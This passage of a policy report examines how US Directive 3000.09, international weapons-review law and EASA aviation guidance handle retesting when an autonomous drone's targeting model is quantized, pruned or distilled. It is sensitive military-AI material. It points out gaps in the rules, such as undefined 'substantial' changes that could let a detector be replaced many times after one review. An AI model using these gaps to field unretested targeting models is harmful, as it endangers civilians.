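| Accuracy on rare objects after heavy pruning | No, redo | Pruning can damage a few classes badly while barely changing the average. |
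| Speed and delay | No, redo | They depend on the chip, the software and the number format. |
| Formal proofs | No, redo | The quantized network is a different function. |
| Equivalence test of an earlier compressed version | No, redo | New weights or calibration data change which decisions flip. |
| Any behavioral test, if the new model is distilled | No, redo | The student has its own weights and can make different mistakes with high confidence. |

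## What weapons rules require when the model changes

Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on autonomous weapons, requires testing, legal review and sometimes high-level approval when a weapon changes. It does not mention quantization, pruning or distillation, so officials must decide whether a compressed model counts as a change. International law leaves a similar decision to each country. European guidance for civil aviation is more specific and treats the converted model as a separate object that needs its own evidence.

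### Which American weapons the directive covers

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public version, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, and a general type, such as one model of tank, does not count as a specific group. If Ukrainian investigators are right that the Molniya drones' software picked out a target on arrival, those drones would be autonomous under the directive. A drone that stays locked on a truck its operator chose would be semi-autonomous.

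The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms. An engineer who compresses the detector on a reconnaissance drone therefore seems to have no duties under it, even if artillery later fires at what the detector reports. For armed systems, four duties could apply to a compressed model.

| Duty | When it applies | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Senior approval | The algorithms of an approved autonomous weapon "substantially differ" from those approved | The military service submits the weapon and three senior officials decide |
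| Testing after changes | "Any further changes" after initial operational testing | The service, as the Pentagon's operational test office directs |
| Additional testing | Monitoring shows that a new design or environment calls for it | The service, with the test and research offices |
| Legal review | The service plans to acquire or modify a weapon | The service |

Senior approval applies to the fewest weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from it, though the testing and legal duties still apply to them. Several kinds of supervised weapon that defend bases, vehicles or ships against objects rather than people are also exempt from senior approval. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June 2026 that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. If that is right, few American weapons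 now in use would need senior approval. But the same article describes a revised targeting doctrine that says future wars may require completely autonomous systems, so more weapons could need approval later.

### Is a compressed model a different algorithm?

The directive requires realistic tests of whole systems, so if the service tested the drone with its 8-bit detector on board, those tests provide evidence for that detector. Compression raises a difficulty when the approval relied partly on tests of the full model, or when someone makes a new compressed version after approval.

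An approved weapon needs new approval if its "system algorithms" change so much that they fall outside what officials approved. The directive doesn't define the phrase. An official could reasonably decide that rounding doesn't change the algorithm, since the network has the same layers and performs the same operations in the same order. Another could argue that an algorithm is a rule for turning images into decisions, and that the rule has changed if the drone decides differently on 5% of images. On that view, officials can't tell whether the weapon needs new approval until testers have compared the original and rounded models.

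Some changes are easier to classify. Distillation replaces the network with a new one, so there is a strong case that the result is a different algorithm. The same is true of pruning that removes a large part of the layers. Adding a new kind of target may also need approval, because the directive lists "intended target sets" as a separate item. In Rane's tests, changing only the calibration images changed some of a classifier's decisions, though few officials would call a new set of calibration images a substantial change.

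The service that owns the weapon first decides whether to submit the new version. A working group from several Pentagon offices can advise on whether a weapon needs approval, but only when a service, command or agency asks.

The officials could remove much of this uncertainty when they first approve a weapon. They could approve one exact engine file and require a new decision for any other, or they could approve any version that stays within a stated margin of the tested one in a paired comparison on specified scenes. The directive permits either approach because the scope of the original approval determines what counts as a substantial difference.

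The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior approval in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the testing requirements, which are in a different part of the directive.

### What a retest has to cover

Regression testing checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. The directive requires testing of any change made after initial operational testing, the first realistic trials with military users. A recompressed detector is a change, so under this rule the service can't argue that the difference is too small to require testing.

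The stated purpose of the testing is to ensure that "critical safety features" have not degraded, but the directive does not define these features, which leaves room to argue about what to test. On a narrow reading, they are features such as the abort command, the lock that keeps the warhead from arming early and the limits on where the drone may fly. A new engine could pass tests of all three and still label ambulances as armored vehicles.

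The rest of the directive better supports a broader reading. It requires monitoring for design changes that call for more testing, so that there is "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will keep avoiding unintended engagements. These include attacks on people or objects that commanders did not mean to target, such as an ambulance that the model mistook for an armored vehicle. But the directive does not quantify "sufficient confidence", so someone has to set a number before testers can work out how many ambulance scenes they need.

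Another provision could miss the effects of compression almost entirely. It requires testers to look for new "operating states", and a change in how the system can move between states may lead to a new trial of the whole weapon. Suppose a drone has three states: search, track and attack. It moves from search to track when a detection's score passes a threshold. If compression lowers one vehicle's score below the threshold, the drone keeps searching. The states and the possible moves between them are the same, and only the images that trigger each move have changed, so a tester who checked the list of states would find nothing new.

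The directive also requires proof that a weapon's algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed" on new data. Its drafters evidently expected models to change after fielding. Each time a drone's model is reprogrammed, it will usually have to be compressed again, and that change also needs a test.

### New guidance and fewer testers

The directive may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. No updated text appears to have become public by late November, so nobody outside the government can tell whether any update covers changes to models.

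The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing national security AI, due within 120 days. These are to cover "conformity verification", which could include checking that the model on a weapon matches the one officials approved. The methods may stay partly classified, so drone makers without clearances might not see all of them.

The White House is stricter about who may change a model. Agencies must make sure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A contractor might need this approval to send a newly compressed detector to a fleet, depending on what counts as material, but the approval would not show that the detector works.

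Testing also requires staff. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to judge weapons independently of their buyers. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size. Since retesting under the directive depends partly on what DOT&E orders, a smaller office could mean fewer or less thorough retests even if the directive itself doesn't change.

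In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer now at GovAI, wants the Pentagon to move faster and lists testing among eight barriers to adopting AI. But he argues that testing should be "modernized, not eliminated", with more money for test environments and for attempts to make systems fail. He warns that gutting the Pentagon's testing capacity could endanger soldiers and make them less willing to use the systems. He also says the best detectors available on edge devices perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of compression, but a military service that relied on laboratory results would be approving a much better detector than the one it flies.

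New organizations may take over some of the testing. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt, a plan for a command devoted to autonomous warfare. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* recommends following an unmanned systems office for developmental testing, and an autonomous warfare task force for operational testing, training and deployment. Putting testing and deployment in one task force should shorten the time between finding a fault and fixing it, but it also gives the people who want to field the weapon a large say in whether it is ready.

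A memorandum on counter-drone systems, which Hegseth signed two days earlier, is the closest the Pentagon has come to a rule on when to repeat a review. Some of these systems, such as Merops, use interceptors that are themselves drones with AI on board. According to the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a copy of the Pentagon's announcement, a service will not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change" creates a new risk.

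That wording is awkward for a compressed model because it makes another review depend on a new risk, and officials usually can't know whether compression has created one until someone tests the result. Much also depends on what counts as a "configuration". If each new engine file is a new configuration, the limit on repeat reviews does not apply to it. If only the airframe, chip and warhead count, a service could replace the detector many times after one review.

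Other parts of the memorandum favor approval. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using a system, and that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Approvers must use test results that another service has accepted, which saves time but could lead them to apply one build's results to another. Legal reviews should take about 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth issued the corrected copy in November.

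### When a modified weapon needs a new legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a country that studies, develops or acquires a "new weapon" to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Each country runs its own reviews and need not publish them. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews and expressly includes modifications.

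The article doesn't mention modifications. In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts an existing weapon as "new" if a modification alters its function, or if someone modifies it after it has passed review. A government that wanted to avoid a second review could argue that a compressed detector still has the same function, finding vehicles.

That answer is weaker for a learned model than for a new engine or a better battery. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* follows the ICRC in describing autonomous weapons as ones that compare sensor data with a predefined target profile. In older weapons the profile can be a short written list, such as a range of speeds and a heat signature, but in a neural network the weights determine what matches. Compression changes the weights, so it can change what the weapon will attack even if nobody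 edits the list of target types.

A new build needs another legal review if the change could alter the lawyers' conclusion, but not if it behaves almost identically to the previous build. International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, so a reviewer needs to know how often the weapon confuses them. If the reviewer's figures came from the full model, the legal conclusion applies to that model and not to the compressed one that will be deployed. A government could have its lawyers state which test results they relied on, and reopen the review when a later version performs outside the range of those results.

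### The Geneva talks

No treaty specifies what to retest when a weapon's model changes, and none will soon. In November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, met in Geneva and agreed only to continue work on autonomous weapons for another two years, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Nearly 100 countries had pushed for binding rules, but decisions require every party's agreement, and the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

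The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), drafted by the treaty's group of governmental experts, contains a partly agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Because this describes what a weapon can do rather than how it works, compressing the model would rarely move a weapon into or out of the category. The experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument in September 2026 but left open whether it would be legally binding. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript of the experts' final session.

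Of the issues in the debate over autonomous weapons, compression affects predictability most. The ICRC has warned that autonomous weapons whose effects are hard to predict and limit make it harder to comply with the rules that protect civilians. Since 2021 it has recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Under such a ban, a government would have trouble showing that a drone complies using only tests of the full model, because those tests do not predict which decisions compression will change.

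### What European aviation guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies civil aircraft, distinguishes between two versions of a model in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The *trained model* is the network at the end of training, and the *inference model* is the version that runs on the aircraft. These are close to what this report calls the full model and the fielded artifact.

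The company applying for approval has to identify each step of the conversion, including the software and hardware used. It then has to verify that conversion and optimization, the steps in which engineers round or prune a network, have not harmed the properties it established for the trained model. It also has to assess the differences between the training computers and the onboard computer, and test the inference model's performance again.

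Suppose a company applies EASA's approach to a detector that warns pilots of nearby drones. It has shown that the trained model finds 95% of drones at one kilometer and that small changes in brightness don't alter the result. After rounding the model to 8 bits, the company has to check both claims on the resulting inference model, because the conversion itself creates a duty to provide evidence. Under Directive 3000.09, by contrast, a new senior approval depends on someone first judging that the algorithms differ substantially.

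This approach also has a gap, because the company checks only the properties it has defined. If it defined only an overall detection rate for drones, the converted model could lose most of its ability to detect one rare type and still pass. A military version would need to list the properties that matter in war, such as how often the detector labels an ambulance as a target.

The concept paper is guidance, not law. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. SAE International and EUROCAE have worked on a joint standard for developing and certifying machine learning in aviation (SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324). EASA's rules do not govern military aircraft, so none of this binds the maker of an attack drone. EASA's work still shows that a safety regulator can write a requirement for compressed models without waiting for a complete theory of how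 compression changes them.

### How much to retest during a war

Drones in Ukraine also change faster than airliners. In a speech reported in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, Hegseth argued for speed, saying that war is changing faster than the process meant to support it. If an enemy adopts new camouflage and a retrained detector has to wait three weeks for approval, troops will spend those weeks fighting with a detector that misses vehicles. Fully retesting each build could also lead developers to release fewer builds, including ones that fix dangerous faults.

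Fielding AI early can bring large gains. Steckler cites a March 2025 CSIS report that found AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from roughly 10–20% to around 70–80%, although the strikes remained imprecise. He adds that some American firms whose early products failed in Ukraine succeeded after they developed and tested their systems on the battlefield.

Battlefield testing is a poor way to find errors in target recognition, because often nobody can check afterward whether a destroyed vehicle was the kind the detector reported. Navigation failures are easier to catch, since a pilot can see at once that a drone has lost its way. A developer may therefore learn about mistaken targets later than about crashes, or never. Those mistakes may harm civilians who never agreed to take part in a trial.

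Updates meant to improve a model can make it worse. Steckler describes a "seesaw effect" in self-driving cars, in which training on data from crashes made the cars swerve so hard that they crashed more often. A detector retrained on new camouflage could get better at detecting camouflaged trucks but worse at detecting farm vehicles. Compression could then add changes that nobody saw in the retrained full model.

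An invented example shows the tradeoff between using a new version immediately and testing it first. A unit flies 100 attack drones a day, and a new version raises the share that hit their intended targets from 60% to 70%. If the unit waits two days for tests, it gets 20 fewer hits. But one new version in ten has a fault that makes one flight in 200 attack a civilian vehicle, so flying a faulty version for those two days causes one such attack on average. Over ten such versions, skipping the tests gains the unit 200 hits and leads, on average, to one attack on a civilian vehicle. Many people living near the front would reject that trade, though some commanders would accept it.

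The tradeoff is so harsh partly because the tests take two days. Once the unit has labeled recordings, running a build through 5,000 recorded scenes on the drone's own computer takes only minutes. If the scenes resembled the flights, a fault that affects one flight in 200 would appear about 25 times, and testers could hold the build back. This is a good argument for requiring an automatic comparison of every build, however urgent the war.

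The harder dispute is over situations that recordings can't test, such as those created by the drone's own errors, or a village unlike any in the data. Testing these takes simulated missions and real flights, which a unit can't repeat several times a day. A workable rule would require such trials only after larger changes, such as a new compression method, chip or type of target, and at fixed intervals in case small changes add up. Between full trials, the unit could keep the last fully tested version and return to it if a newer one caused problems.

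Someone would still have to set the largest acceptable loss for the automatic comparison. The unit knows best how much harm a delay does, but it also has the strongest reason to accept a loose limit. An independent office such as DOT&E could set the limit in advance for each type of weapon and let the unit run the comparison. This would need far fewer testers than reviewing every build.
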